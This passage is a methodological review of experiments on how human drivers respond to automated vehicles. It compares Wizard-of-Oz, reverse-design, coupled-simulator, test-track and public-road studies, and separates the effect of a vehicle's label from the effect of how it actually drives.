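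The researchers report the professional driver's average speed in each condition for the stretch where participants followed the Prius, but not for the approach, where they measured the critical gap. Even a small difference in approach speed could affect that gap. Suppose a participant always lowers a hand when the car is 80 metres away, whatever its speed. The critical gap is then 7.2 seconds at 40 km/h and 6.9 seconds at 42 km/h. If the professional had driven 2 km/h faster as an "AV", the gap would have shrunk by 0.3 seconds without any effect of the label. On the stretch they did report, he drove 1.1 km/h faster as an "AV". A difference of that size on the approach would shrink the gap by about 0.2 seconds. The researchers recorded the data they needed to compare the approach speeds directly.

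Training can help. The Stanford driver first learned the route without the costume, then practised wearing it in a quiet area, and finally drove the route in costume when no pedestrians were around. He repeated each step until he was comfortable. During the experiment, a coordinator radioed him each pedestrian's direction, distance and approximate walking speed so that he could arrive at the same time as the pedestrian. Rothenbücher and colleagues still found the timing quite challenging.

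Scheiter, Domes and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Standardizing Wizard of Oz Driving Behavior*, recommend giving wizards equipment to help them. Bengler, Omozik and Müller mention adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, and lane-keeping assistance, but a wizard using these may imitate the driver aids already on sale instead of a future AV. Researchers can tell wizards to drive like a professional limousine driver, describe how to brake and change lanes, or set numerical limits on speed and acceleration. Since a wizard can hardly watch several numbers while driving, the chapter suggests describing the style in words and using numbers afterwards to check his driving.

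Wizards find it harder to behave consistently when participants can influence them. Habibovic and colleagues expect wizard and participant to adapt to each other somewhat. When a participant refused to give way at the German narrow passage, for example, one wizard might reverse and another might wait, so participants would learn different things about AVs.

The reverse design largely avoids this problem, because the program's behavior doesn't depend on which label the participant has seen. In the overtaking experiment, only the experimenter's acting could vary from one participant to the next.

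### Guessing what the researchers want

People who know they are in an experiment often try to guess its purpose and act as they think the researchers expect. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for the clues that lead them to do this. A participant who fully believes the deception can still respond to these clues.

Soni and colleagues didn't mention AVs to participants until the day of the experiment, so that nobody would read up on them. But participants were then told how to tell the two versions of the Prius apart and rated their trust after every run, so they could probably guess that the researchers were comparing an AV with a human driver. They could easily have given the result they thought the researchers wanted by lowering a hand a second later.

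It's less obvious which way participants would have leaned. Some might have thought they should be wary of a new technology, while others, many of them engineers, might have wanted to show confidence in it. The written texts gave a much clearer hint. Participants who had just read that the car's abilities ensure "safe driving" could guess that they should let it come closer. If participants were following such hints, those who read about the car's failings would have asked for larger gaps, but on average their gaps became slightly smaller. This is some evidence that participants weren't simply doing what the texts suggested.

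Mohammad and colleagues asked participants to drive as they normally would. Demand characteristics could have hidden an effect in this experiment, because participants who saw themselves as sensible drivers might have deliberately treated both cars alike once they realised that the researchers were comparing them.

The cyclist experiment gives an idea of how much attention alone can change behaviour. In the ten seconds before they passed the car, cyclists looked at it 27% of the time when they knew nothing about it, and 45% of the time when they had to say whether it had a driver. They also slowed down slightly more, to 84% of their top speed instead of 86%, whether or not a driver was visible. The session with this instruction always came second and included an extra task of reading letters from a sign, so the instruction may not account for all of the change. It was also a stronger instruction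 than a briefing on how to recognise an AV. Even so, people clearly behave somewhat differently when they are looking out for an AV than when they happen to meet one.

A more conspicuous label ensures that participants notice it but also makes the purpose of the study easier to guess. Researchers can reduce this problem by showing each participant only one version of the car, which leaves nothing to compare but requires more participants. They can also ask people at the end what they thought the study was about. The surest solution is for people not to know they are in a study, as in the American freeway experiment that gave a research car two different appearances. This prevents drivers from changing their behavior to please the researchers, but it also means they can't consent to taking part.

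### Consent, debriefing and safety

People normally know what they are consenting to, but these experiments only work if they don't. Participants in a driver study agree to take part, though the researchers mislead them about one feature of the experiment. Passers-by at Stanford had not agreed to anything when the car drove up and its cameras filmed them. Rothenbücher and colleagues had approval from the university's research compliance office, and interviewers explained the study to anyone who stopped. The researchers analysed the footage of all 67 people, but showed it in meetings and publications only with permission. Thirty-seven people gave no interview, including cyclists who were riding too fast to stop safely, and some of the 37 may never have learned that they were in a study.

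The Stanford team also made the car behave worse on the second day to imitate an AV with unreliable pedestrian detection. The car approached faster, stopped later, and briefly moved forward again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. A person was driving and could stop, but he was looking through fabric, and the pedestrians had not agreed to be startled. This is the hardest part of these studies to defend, because volunteers on a closed road could have provided much of the same information.

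Most researchers who deceive participants tell them the truth afterwards, which is called debriefing. Berge and colleagues explained to cyclists at the end of the experiment how the vehicle had really been controlled. Habibovic and colleagues suggest informing everyone only after the whole experiment is over, for example by e-mail, so that early participants can't reveal the method to later ones. An e-mail also spares people from learning face to face that they were fooled. Habibovic and colleagues saw no sign that anyone was offended, though e-mail gives researchers little chance to see how people react.

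Prompt debriefing could keep drivers from trusting real AVs too much. Nine men in the Dutch experiment read that the Prius could "fully detect its environment", when it had no automated driving system. If they believed this and nobody corrected it, they might rely on a real AV to brake for them on the way home. Soni and colleagues describe interviewing participants at the end but do not mention telling them who had been driving.

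Habibovic and colleagues cite several works that raise ethical concerns about deceiving participants. One is Laurel Riek's 2012 review of Wizard-of-Oz studies with robots, which proposed reporting guidelines. Similar guidelines could also help driver research. Bengler, Omozik and Müller find that Wizard-of-Oz studies with cars lack a systematic approach to both ethics and experimental procedure. They recommend recording how the wizard drove and the position and speed of surrounding traffic, and using interviews and video to check how participants experienced the illusion. *Wizards of WoZ* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2019) describes plans for a workshop on hidden-driver studies to discuss how to keep everyone involved safe and how to answer ethics boards' concerns.

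Other road users can also become involved without knowing it. The Dutch team worked on a public road and started a run only when nobody else was nearby, but other vehicles still sometimes disturbed the Prius. Those drivers met a car with a false "Self-driving" sticker and a participant who might be about to overtake it. Streubel advises researchers to study safety-critical events and conflicts on test tracks. For the cyclist experiment, Berge and colleagues closed a campus path at weekends, fenced it off and posted guards at the entrances.

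Such precautions can change the behaviour the researchers want to study. One cyclist felt safer because the car was on campus instead of on the street, and added, "I know I'm participating in the experiment." Several drivers in the German narrow-passage study also felt safer because they were on a test track. A simulator protects everyone, including bystanders, but participants are even more certain that the other car can't hurt them.

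## What does each design measure, and what does it leave out?

A Wizard-of-Oz study can measure how people's driving changes when they believe a computer is driving the car with the roof sensor, but it can't show how they drive around an actual AV, because there is none in the experiment. This would be true even if every participant believed the deception, nobody guessed what the researchers were looking for, and the wizard drove the same way every time.

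### What each comparison subtracts

To separate the two questions, let Y(b, m) be a driver's average response, such as the critical gap, when the driver holds belief b about the other car and that car moves in way m. The belief b is either *human* or *automated*. The movement m can come from a person (*human*), a program written in advance (*script*) or the software of a real AV (*controller*).

Soni and colleagues had the same professional drive the Prius in both conditions and changed only what participants believed. Their Wizard-of-Oz design estimates:

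Y(automated, human) − Y(human, human)

Mohammad and colleagues used the same programmed manoeuvres under both labels, so their reverse design estimates:

Y(automated, script) − Y(human, script)

In each case the movement is the same on both sides of the minus sign, and only the belief differs. Both are therefore label effects. Someone who wants to know what happens when AVs replace ordinary cars needs a different quantity:

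Y(automated, controller) − Y(human, human)

Here the belief and the movement both change. Subtracting Y(automated, human) and adding it back splits the quantity into two parts:

[Y(automated, human) − Y(human, human)] + [Y(automated, controller) − Y(automated, human)]

The first bracket is the label effect, which a Wizard-of-Oz study measures. The second is the behaviour effect, which is the change in the driver's reaction when software controls the car instead of a person, while the driver believes in both cases that the car is automated. A Wizard-of-Oz study can't estimate the behaviour effect because it doesn't measure Y(automated, controller).

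The reverse design is a step further away, because it has no human-driven car to serve as a baseline. Getting from its result to the practical question takes three brackets:

[Y(human, script) − Y(human, human)] + [Y(automated, script) − Y(human, script)] + [Y(automated, controller) − Y(automated, script)]

Researchers measure only the middle bracket. They could make the first bracket small by copying the script from recordings of human drivers, or the last one small by copying it from recordings of an AV. They can't do both with one script unless AVs and human drivers move alike.

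### An invented example

In an invented example, drivers waiting at a junction have an average critical gap of 7.0 seconds in front of an ordinary car, 6.5 seconds in front of a wizard's "AV" and 7.4 seconds in front of a real AV.

A Wizard-of-Oz study would report that the critical gap falls by 0.5 seconds, so at 40 km/h drivers would let the "AV" come about 5.6 metres closer. But in front of the real AV, the critical gap rises by 0.4 seconds, or about 4.4 metres. The label effect is −0.5 seconds and the behaviour effect is +0.9 seconds. Perhaps the real AV slows when it detects a waiting car and then speeds up again, so drivers can't tell whether it will give way.

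The study in this example correctly measured the effect of belief, but a traffic forecast that uses the 0.5-second fall will predict shorter queues in side streets when the queues will actually grow. Recruiting more participants wouldn't correct the forecast, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the effect of belief, which isn't the quantity required for the forecast.

### When can the two effects be added?

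A separate study could measure a behaviour effect by having real AV software drive a car that participants believe a person is driving, as Scarì and colleagues did in a simulator. This gives Y(human, controller) − Y(human, human). Adding that result to the label effect from a Wizard-of-Oz study gives their combined effect only if the car's movement changes drivers' responses by the same amount whether they believe a person or software is driving.

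The table continues the invented example, with two possible values for the missing combination.

| What the driver believes | A person drives | AV software drives |
|---|---|---|
| A person is driving | 7.0 s | 7.9 s or 8.3 s |
| A computer is driving | 6.5 s | 7.4 s |

If the missing value is 7.9 seconds, the software adds 0.9 seconds under both beliefs. The two studies would report −0.5 and +0.9, which add up to the true change of +0.4. But hesitant driving might worry people more when they think a person is responsible, because that person might be drunk or looking at a phone. The missing value could then be 8.3 seconds. The second study would report +1.3, and the sum would be +0.8, twice the true change.

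Adding the effects is most reasonable when drivers decide before they have learned much from the other car's movement. In the overtaking experiment, for example, the oncoming car was at least 240 metres away and its braking made no detectable difference. Adding them is less reasonable when drivers have to interpret what the car is doing. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, distinguish behaviour that moves a road user from behaviour that gives others information about where the road user intends to go. A car that slows down for someone does both, and the label can change how a driver interprets the slowing. A driver who thinks the car is an AV may conclude that it has detected them and will yield. If they think a person is driving, they may consider other explanations, such as that the person is looking for a house number.

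The effect of the label may depend on how the car drives. *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022) presents several questionnaire studies. In one, 622 people rated how angry various annoying manoeuvres would make them, and those told that an AV had made the manoeuvres reported more anger than those told that a human driver had. In another, on everyday situations such as following a car, people were about equally willing to be polite to both. Liu suggests that people may treat AVs differently only when the AVs drive badly. If so, an experiment in which the wizard drives well could miss a label effect that would appear when a real AV braked for no visible reason.

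The surveys don't establish this, because they used different questionnaires and asked people what they would feel or do. Liu also offers other explanations for the second result, such as that respondents may have paid little attention to the type of car. But the simulator experiment with 114 drivers also suggests it. Reddy treats AVs' appearance and driving style as separate factors, and drivers' caution in front of recognisable AVs depended on how those AVs had driven earlier in the trip.

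The choice of measure can also limit how large an effect a study can show. In Leeds, when the other car moved aside, drivers went first in 95% of the trials without a display. A label that raised this percentage by ten points in other situations could raise it by at most five here. For this reason, effects on percentages often don't add up, even when the underlying psychology is simple.

### Each driver's move changes the other's next move

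So far m has stood for a fixed way of moving, such as approaching at 40 km/h. On a real road, the approaching car's movement also depends on what the participant does. For example, the participant edges forward from a side street, and the approaching car slows down. The participant takes this as a sign to go and pulls out, so the car brakes harder. If the car had kept its speed at the start, the participant might have stopped and waited. To describe such an encounter, m has to be a rule for how the car responds to the participant, rather than a fixed way of moving.

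Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, criticise most models of driving for assuming that the driver of interest responds to the other car but the other car doesn't respond in turn. They consider this acceptable for car-following, where the car in front usually doesn't adjust to the one behind, but not for merging or negotiating at junctions. Joining two such models doesn't solve the problem, because neither simulated driver has any expectation of how the other will react.

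In their alternative, each driver has a plan, a belief about what the other will do, and a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Drivers reveal their plans by how they move or by signalling, and each updates their belief about the other. A driver makes a new plan only when the risk seems to exceed the limit. Someone with a high limit can therefore carry on while a more cautious driver slows down and makes the situation safe for both. The 2023 paper shows only that the model produces plausible merging in a simulation. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) uses it to explain how human drivers merge, from their decisions down to their use of the controls.

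In a model like this, a label affects behaviour through the driver's belief. A driver who thinks that AVs always yield sees less risk in going, and so carries on for longer. A real AV might then brake early and confirm the belief, or brake so late that the driver gives up. In another invented example, the label alone leads a driver to accept a gap 0.2 seconds shorter. The AV slows a little in response, which encourages the driver to accept a gap another 0.1 seconds shorter. More braking takes off another 0.05 seconds, and so on. The total is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + …, or 0.4 seconds. With a car that kept a fixed speed, an experiment would measure only the first 0.2 seconds. If the AV instead refused to give way, leading the driver to reverse half of each change, the total would be 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.05 − …, or about 0.13 seconds.

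The experiments differ in how much the other car could respond:

| What controls the other car | How it responds to the participant | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| A wizard free to react | As a person would | German narrow passage |
| A wizard told to keep fixed speeds | Barely | Dutch field test |
| A script | Not at all | Overtaking simulator, Leeds narrow passage |
| AV software | As its developers programmed or trained it to | Neither deceptive design |

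The professional driver in the Dutch test responded a little to participants. He began to speed up from 40 to 60 km/h when the participant pulled out behind him, and after being overtaken he returned to 60 km/h and followed them. But he couldn't make room for someone who wanted a smaller gap, or close up to discourage them. The hidden driver in Germany could negotiate, but those encounters show how two people get past each other at a narrow passage when one thinks the other is a machine.

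### Were these encounters interactions at all?

Markkula and colleagues define interaction more precisely. They start from a "space-sharing conflict", a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to use the same space at the same time in the near future. An interaction takes place when at least two of them act differently than they would have without the conflict. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review that adopts this definition, gives the example of two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights. They usually aren't interacting, because one has a green light and the other a red one.

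Markkula and colleagues state that one road user adapting to another isn't enough to count as an interaction. For example, there is no interaction if a pedestrian waits for a car and the driver passes without slowing or paying noticeable attention. The critical-gap test in the Netherlands was similar, since the Prius went by at the same speed whatever the participant did. In the overtaking simulator, too, only the participant adapted. By this definition, both experiments measured how people respond to a car, but not how they interact with one.

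The definition is open to argument because it depends on what an observer can infer. Markkula and colleagues allow that their pedestrian example could count as an interaction if the driver had seen the pedestrian and was deliberately ignoring them to show that the car wouldn't yield. A participant in Leeds could have read the same intention into a scripted car that kept going. For that participant, the encounter was an interaction until the point where a real driver would have reacted and the scripted car didn't, so the participant's first move may have been quite realistic even if the rest of the encounter wasn't. Some of the many collisions in Leeds probably happened because the oncoming car never braked to avoid them.

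This matters little for the headway that drivers keep behind another car, as Siebinga and colleagues' exception for car-following implies, but it matters a great deal at a narrow passage, where the interaction is about who will give way.

### What a stand-in can't do

Even a wizard who is free to react doesn't drive like an AV. A person won't stop for a plastic bag that a sensor has mistaken for an obstacle, or hesitate at a junction because a program can't predict what a cyclist will do. Researchers can tell the wizard to imitate such mistakes, but only the ones they have thought of. Software may also keep a steadier distance than a person or be better at noticing a car in the next lane, and the wizard can't show drivers that either.

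Liu cites accident figures that suggest such differences matter. In one analysis, more than 60% of crashes involving AVs were rear-end collisions, whereas in another, 14% of conventional cars in crashes had been hit from behind. The first figure counts crashes and the second counts cars, so they aren't directly comparable. If every crash involved two cars, the 14% would correspond to 28% of crashes, which is still much lower than 60%. The AV figures, published in 2020 or before, are for early AVs. Liu thinks the AVs probably behaved in ways that the drivers behind them didn't expect. This is worth testing, but an experiment can't test it if the wizard brakes like a good chauffeur.

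Liu (2024), in *Machines meet humans on the social road*, contrasts two views of AVs. In the first, AVs are superior drivers without human weaknesses. Many safety simulations rest on this view and, according to Liu, often overlook or oversimplify the social side of driving. In the second, human and machine drivers are different and incompatible, so mixing them can lead to unexpected and sometimes harmful results. Liu finds initial evidence for the second view in surveys, simulators, test tracks, road observations and accident data, and describes several risks: drivers may behave aggressively towards AVs or exploit them, AVs may make people drive worse, and people may find it harder to join traffic that contains AVs.

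The deceptive designs can detect some of these risks. If people are aggressive towards an AV merely because it is a machine, or exploit it because they have heard that it always stops, labelling a car as an AV should be enough to reveal this. But an AV can influence how people drive only if it drives differently from them. *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles* found that as the share of AVs in a simulator rose, participants followed more closely, varied their speed less and pulled away faster at traffic lights, which the study calls "social contagion". An experiment with a single Prius, driven in the ordinary way by a professional, cannot test for this effect because participants see no different driving style to copy.

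### What drivers can't learn in an afternoon

People who share the road with AVs every day will learn how the cars behave. A commuter may notice that a certain company's cars always wait for a gap of seven seconds, or that they stop if someone inches forward. This knowledge may affect the commuter's driving more than any sticker does.

The experiments give participants little chance to learn this. In the Dutch test, each man followed the "AV" for a total of only about six minutes. Participants in the overtaking simulator encountered the "AV" far more often, but each time they saw it for only a few seconds before they had to decide. They then drove away from it or waited for it to pass.

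Longer sessions wouldn't solve the problem, because more exposure helps only if the car behaves like the AVs that people will meet on the road. After ten hours with a wizard, participants would know very well how that wizard drives, and would have learned to associate a roof sensor with human driving. If the car followed a script, they would learn the script instead.

Drivers' experience with AVs can also change the label effect. Suppose a driver initially expects AVs to give way 80% of the time, and holds this view about as firmly as if they had seen four out of five AVs do so. The driver then meets 20 AVs, of which 10 give way. Combining the imagined and real encounters gives a new estimate of 14 out of 25, or 56%. If the original view was as firm as if it rested on 50 encounters, the same experience would lower the estimate only to 50 out of 70, or 71%. A label effect measured on the first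 day could therefore fade within weeks or last for years, depending on how firmly people hold their expectations and how closely AVs' behavior matches them.

### In defence of deceiving drivers

Scarì and colleagues write that studies of both deceptive kinds "do not expose participants to actual AV behaviours" and therefore give "only limited insight into the interactions between HDVs and actual AVs". They still call these studies valuable for understanding how drivers adapt when a vehicle appears to be automated. They also criticise developers of AV software for often testing it against recordings of human drivers, which can't react to what the AV does.

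A defender of the deceptive designs can reply that isolating the effect of a belief requires keeping the car's movement the same. Soni and colleagues noted that earlier studies assumed AVs drive differently from human drivers, and set out to study an AV that behaves like an HDV. Separating belief from movement helps in choosing a remedy. If drivers cut in front of AVs because of a conspicuous roof sensor, the manufacturer could make it less visible, but if they cut in because AVs leave long gaps, the remedy is to change the following distance. A study that compared real AVs with ordinary cars, and changed the belief and the movement together, couldn't show which remedy would work.

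This is a good reason to run such experiments, but it doesn't answer the criticism, which is about interactions rather than beliefs. Researchers also don't need a wizard or a script to isolate the effect of belief. They could let the same AV software drive under both labels and estimate Y(automated, controller) − Y(human, controller). The software would follow the same rule for responding under both labels, but the car's movements would differ because bolder participants would provoke different responses. The estimate would therefore include the label's indirect effects through the car's responses, which a fixed path leaves out.

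Another defence is that belief matters most in early encounters. Someone who has never met an AV has only news reports, rumour and the car's appearance to go on, and cities will keep introducing AVs to such people for years. This argument is convincing for decisions that drivers make as soon as they see the car, but less so when they can watch it for a few seconds first. In the Leeds study, far more participants said the car's sideways movement was important than said the label was, even though few of them can have had much experience of AVs. These beliefs also go out of date as more people see how AVs drive.

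The weakest defence of studying label effects is that they may outlast results about real AVs. A company can change how its cars merge with an overnight software update, so a careful study of last year's version may describe a car that no longer exists, while a label effect isn't tied to any version. But people's expectations of AVs come partly from what AVs do. If an update makes the cars more assertive, drivers who used to push in ahead of them will find that it no longer works, and they will expect something different from a car with a roof sensor. Researchers could find out how long label effects last by repeating the same experiment every few years. Until they do, a study of a real AV at least has the advantage that its result was true of some car on the road.

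## What changes when software really controls the other car?

In the merging experiment by Scarì and colleagues, participants believed a person was driving the other car, as in a reverse Wizard-of-Oz experiment, but in half of the trials AV software drove it and responded to their actions. Participants looked at the software-driven car for longer and felt less safe around it, although merges with it ended in much the same way as merges between two people.

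Other researchers have studied people driving behind an AV on a test track, or near one on public roads. These studies are more realistic in some ways, but in one much-cited field test the "AV" only followed a speed profile the researchers had calculated beforehand. On public roads, researchers usually can't tell whether a driver noticed that the car was automated.

### Merging with a person or with software

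The software was an interaction-aware controller, which uses a model of human driving to predict how the other driver would respond to each manoeuvre it could make. It then scores the predicted outcomes on criteria such as safety and comfort, and chooses the manoeuvre with the best score. If it predicts that the other driver will drop back when it speeds up, it may speed up, and how the merge goes then depends on whether the prediction was right.

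Developers have mostly tested these controllers on simulated drivers or on very few people. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced the controller that Scarì's team used and tested it with eight participants, who saw the road from above. A later evaluation of another controller recorded the brain activity of 24 participants, but each encountered the controller only three times.

Scarì and colleagues compared the controller with human drivers in a coupled simulator, which links two drivers. The Leeds researchers had only pretended to have such a link. Twenty people took part in ten pairs. Each had a steering wheel, pedals and a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes, and wore noise-cancelling headphones so that the two couldn't talk.

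The researchers told the participants that they would meet only each other. Each trial began with both cars on cruise control, so that they reached the merge at speeds and positions the researchers had chosen. At the start of the merging lane, a sign and a sound signalled that the participant had full control. After ten practice trials against each other, each participant drove 40 trials in random order, ten in each of four conditions:

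| Participant's position | Who controlled the other car | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| On the highway | The other participant | 2 |
| Joining from the ramp | The other participant | 1 |
| On the highway | The controller | 5 |
| Joining from the ramp | The controller | 6 |

Participants collided with the controller 11 times and with each other 3 times, a difference that was not significant. Every meeting between two participants involved one driver on the highway and one on the ramp, so the 200 trials in each of the first two conditions seem to come from the same 200 meetings, while the controller's 400 trials were separate meetings. If so, 1.5% of meetings between participants ended in a collision, compared with 2.75% of meetings with the controller.

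Collisions were so rare that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers would have needed about 1,500 encounters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1.5% to 3%. They also left the collisions out of their other analyses, which removed more of the worst encounters with the controller than with human drivers.

In the remaining trials, the car already on the highway usually stayed in front. Whether a person or the controller drove the other car affected how often the participant on the ramp got in front (p = 0.024), but the researchers consider the difference slight. From these outcomes alone, they write, one would conclude that the controller merged about as well as a person.

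The other measures were less favourable. Participants spent significantly longer looking at the controller's car, both from the highway and from the ramp. Scarì and colleagues interpret this as a higher workload, because drivers may need to look longer at a car they find hard to understand. But they measured total looking time from when participants took control until the merging car crossed the line, so if merges with the controller took longer, the total would have risen even if participants spent the same share of their time looking.

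Participants also reported how safe they felt during each trial by pressing buttons on the steering wheel. As the merging car crossed the line, they reported feeling safe less often and unsafe more often if the controller was driving the other car. The researchers single out the trials with the participant on the ramp, and suggest that the controller may have driven less smoothly and predictably than a person.

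As in the overtaking and Leeds experiments, no person drove the car that was labelled human-driven. In this experiment, however, the car responded to the participant. Participants believed throughout that they were dealing with a person, so their expectations of AVs can't explain the differences, which must come from how the controller drove. Drivers who know that the other car is automated might interpret the same hesitation differently, so the results may not carry over to them. Scarì and colleagues propose testing this by telling only one of two groups about the AV.

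Some participants may have guessed the truth. Each met cars in three colours but knew of only one other participant, and most were students or researchers at TU Delft already familiar with AVs. The researchers do not report asking whether anyone was suspicious.

### Learning to recognise the software's car

The participants' cars were yellow and blue, and the controller's were green and grey. The instructions didn't mention the colours. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 participants said cars of different colours had behaved differently, and 8 of the 13 considered the differences substantial. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Another described the yellow car as normal and the green and grey ones as aggressive and reckless.

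Asking about colour encourages people to look for differences between colours, as Scarì and colleagues acknowledge. In the overtaking experiment, participants were moderately certain that two identically programmed cars behaved differently. In the merging experiment, participants had not been told that software drove the green and grey cars, yet the complaints that the researchers quote are mostly about those cars. This makes it more likely that participants noticed a real difference. A few complained about only the green car or only the grey one, which is harder to explain because the same controller drove both.

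Some participants then used the colour to decide how to drive. One said that when the colour indicated dangerous behaviour, they would try to overtake so that the other car's changes of speed wouldn't affect them. Another was "much more careful around the green and grey cars" and let them go ahead. Of the 13 who had noticed a difference, 5 said they had taken the initiative and 7 said they had become more cautious.

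These participants each met the controller only 20 times, but several came to associate a colour with a way of driving and planned around it, in effect making their own label. This comes only from their own accounts of how they drove.

The experiment tested one research controller, which originally treated the car as a single moving point. Scarì and colleagues substituted a model that steers like a real vehicle, and then had to re-tune the weights the controller gives to different outcomes. Other weights might have made the car drive more gently or more decisively, so the results don't show how participants would respond to the original controller, let alone to a commercial AV.

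The equipment caused problems too. The virtual cars had no rear-view mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to see a car beside or behind them, when many real drivers would have glanced at a mirror. The headsets were tiring, so participants may have turned their heads less in later trials, although the random order should have spread this over all four conditions. Small network delays slightly changed the cars' positions when participants took control.

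Using a real person as the comparison also has a drawback. In the trials with a human, every participant encountered the same driver. If that driver was unusually considerate, the controller would look worse.

### Following an AV on a test track

For *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (2019), Rahmati and colleagues had nine people drive behind an automated Chevrolet Bolt at Texas A&M University. The participants did not know what kind of car they were following, as Zhang and Talebpour explain in *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2023). Reviewers still often cite the study as evidence that people follow automated vehicles more closely.

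Three cars drove in a line. The participant drove the third and was told simply to follow. The researchers took five pairs of cars from recordings of traffic on the US 101 freeway, and the driver of the first car copied the speeds of the leading car in each pair. In one scenario, the second car copied the speeds of the human driver who had followed that leading car in the recording. In the other, it used the speeds an automated system would have chosen behind the same leader.

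The researchers calculated the automated system's speeds from a formula:

acceleration = 1.0 × (acceleration of the car in front) + 0.58 × (its speed minus own speed) + 0.1 × (gap minus target gap)

If the car in front is travelling at a steady speed, 1 m/s faster than the car behind, and the gap is 5 metres longer than the target, the system accelerates at 0.58 + 0.5, or 1.08 m/s². The researchers also limited the speed so that the car could always stop safely. The resulting profile was much like the human one, but smoother.

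The Bolt therefore made no driving decisions of its own. This matters less for car-following than it would for merging. The study shows how nine people reacted to a car that drove more smoothly, but it can't show how people react to knowing that they are behind an AV.

Texas A&M Engineering's *Transportation Research Board recognizes graduate students for contribution to field* (2019) quotes Rahmati as saying that drivers felt more comfortable behind the AV, "drove closer" and gave less weight to the risk of a crash. If the drivers really didn't know what they were following, trust in AVs can't have been the reason. A car that changes speed gradually gives the driver behind less reason to leave a large gap, whether a person or software controls it.

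Mahdinia, Mohammadnazar and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of automated vehicles in mixed traffic*, analysed the same nine drivers. They describe the lead car as an AV in both scenarios, running a human speed profile in one and an automated profile in the other. Drivers following the automated profile varied their speed and acceleration less, used less fuel and had a longer time to collision, which is the time until two cars would hit each other if both kept their current speeds. But Zhang and Talebpour reported no significant difference in the drivers' average spacing.

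Zhang and Talebpour fitted a standard car-following model to each of these drivers' runs. The headway that drivers seemed to aim for was almost the same in both scenarios, at 1.52 seconds behind the human profile and 1.53 behind the automated one (p = 0.98). The estimated random variation in their acceleration was lower behind the automated profile, at 0.11 compared with 0.38 behind the human one (p < 0.0001). Zhang and Talebpour conclude that people drive with less uncertainty behind an AV. The drivers may also just have had an easier task, since a smoother lead car requires fewer corrections.

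They still argue that spacing changed and that averages hide the change. They compared each driver's spacing over time behind the two profiles, using a method that lines up similar moments even if one run lags behind the other. Spacing differed more than speed or acceleration. But the method measures only the size of a difference, so it can't show whether drivers moved closer. A driver's spacing would also vary somewhat between two runs behind the same profile, and the analysis has no such pairs for comparison.

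These three papers all depend on the same nine people, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. They agree best that drivers drove more steadily when the car ahead did.

In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) varied whether drivers could recognise the AV. Ten drivers made 14 runs each, behind cars that either held constant speeds between 10 and 60 km/h or varied their speed. When the AV looked like any other car, the researchers found no significant difference in how drivers followed it and a human-driven car. When drivers could tell them apart, some changed how they followed and others didn't.

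Zhao and colleagues grouped the ten drivers into "AV-believers", "AV-skeptics" and drivers insensitive to the difference. They conclude that people's responses depend on their trust in the technology rather than on how the AV actually drives. This supports the idea from the overtaking experiment that labels may affect individuals without affecting the average.

The evidence for these three groups is thin. The clustering method divides people into however many groups the researchers choose, and it would find groups even in random variation. The groups are named for trust but were based on how people drove, so trust may not explain the differences between them. The lack of a difference behind the unrecognisable AV is less surprising than it sounds, because an AV at a constant 40 km/h moves very much like a human-driven car at the same constant speed. Ten drivers are also too few to rule out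 a modest effect in the other runs.

### Recordings from public roads

Companies that develop AVs have published data from their cars' sensors, which track the vehicles around them. Researchers can use these recordings to measure how people drive near a real AV that responds to traffic. The drivers don't know they are being studied, they want to get somewhere, and a mistake could cause a real crash. No Wizard-of-Oz, simulator or test-track experiment combines all of these conditions.

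In return, researchers give up control over who meets the AV, where and when. They can't ask the drivers what they noticed, and they can't have an ordinary car make the same journey through the same traffic. If people drive closer to an AV than to other cars, the reason could be what they think of AVs, how the AV drives, or the streets where the company chose to test it.

*Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, by Zhang, Masoud and Masoud, used more than 1,000 hours of recordings from Lyft's AVs on a fixed urban route. It compared drivers following an AV with drivers following ordinary cars, both in the Lyft data and in older recordings of two freeways and a city street. Drivers kept shorter and less variable headways behind the AVs. This difference is in the same direction as the one Rahmati described for the Texas drivers, and here the AVs were driving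 themselves in real traffic.

The researchers wanted to include only drivers who knew they were behind an AV, so they looked for sudden changes in headway. If the AV had changed speed shortly before, they treated the change in headway as an ordinary reaction to that. If it hadn't, they assumed the driver had just recognised the AV, and kept only the data from then on. When they found no such change, they assumed the driver had known all along because the cars looked distinctive.

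Inferring what a driver has noticed from a change in headway is risky, because headway can also change when the driver looks at a phone or decides to hurry. The filter could also create some of the effect it was meant to help measure. A driver who catches up with another car typically starts with a long headway and settles into a shorter one. If the filter counts that settling as the moment of recognition, it removes the long headways behind AVs but not those behind ordinary cars.

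Alhuraish and colleagues studied cut-ins using recordings from Waymo's AVs. They wrote a program to detect lane changes in 25,906 scenes, each about nine seconds long, and found 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars.

| Measure | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| The same, at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
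| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median smallest distance during the lane change | 12.10 m | 13.21 m |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers typically left about two metres less space when cutting in front of a Waymo car, and the difference was almost as large when the researchers compared cut-ins at similar speeds. The Dutch field test also found smaller critical gaps. But gaps under five metres, the most dangerous ones, were less common in front of Waymo's cars, even though a driver counting on the AV to brake would have most reason to take those gaps.

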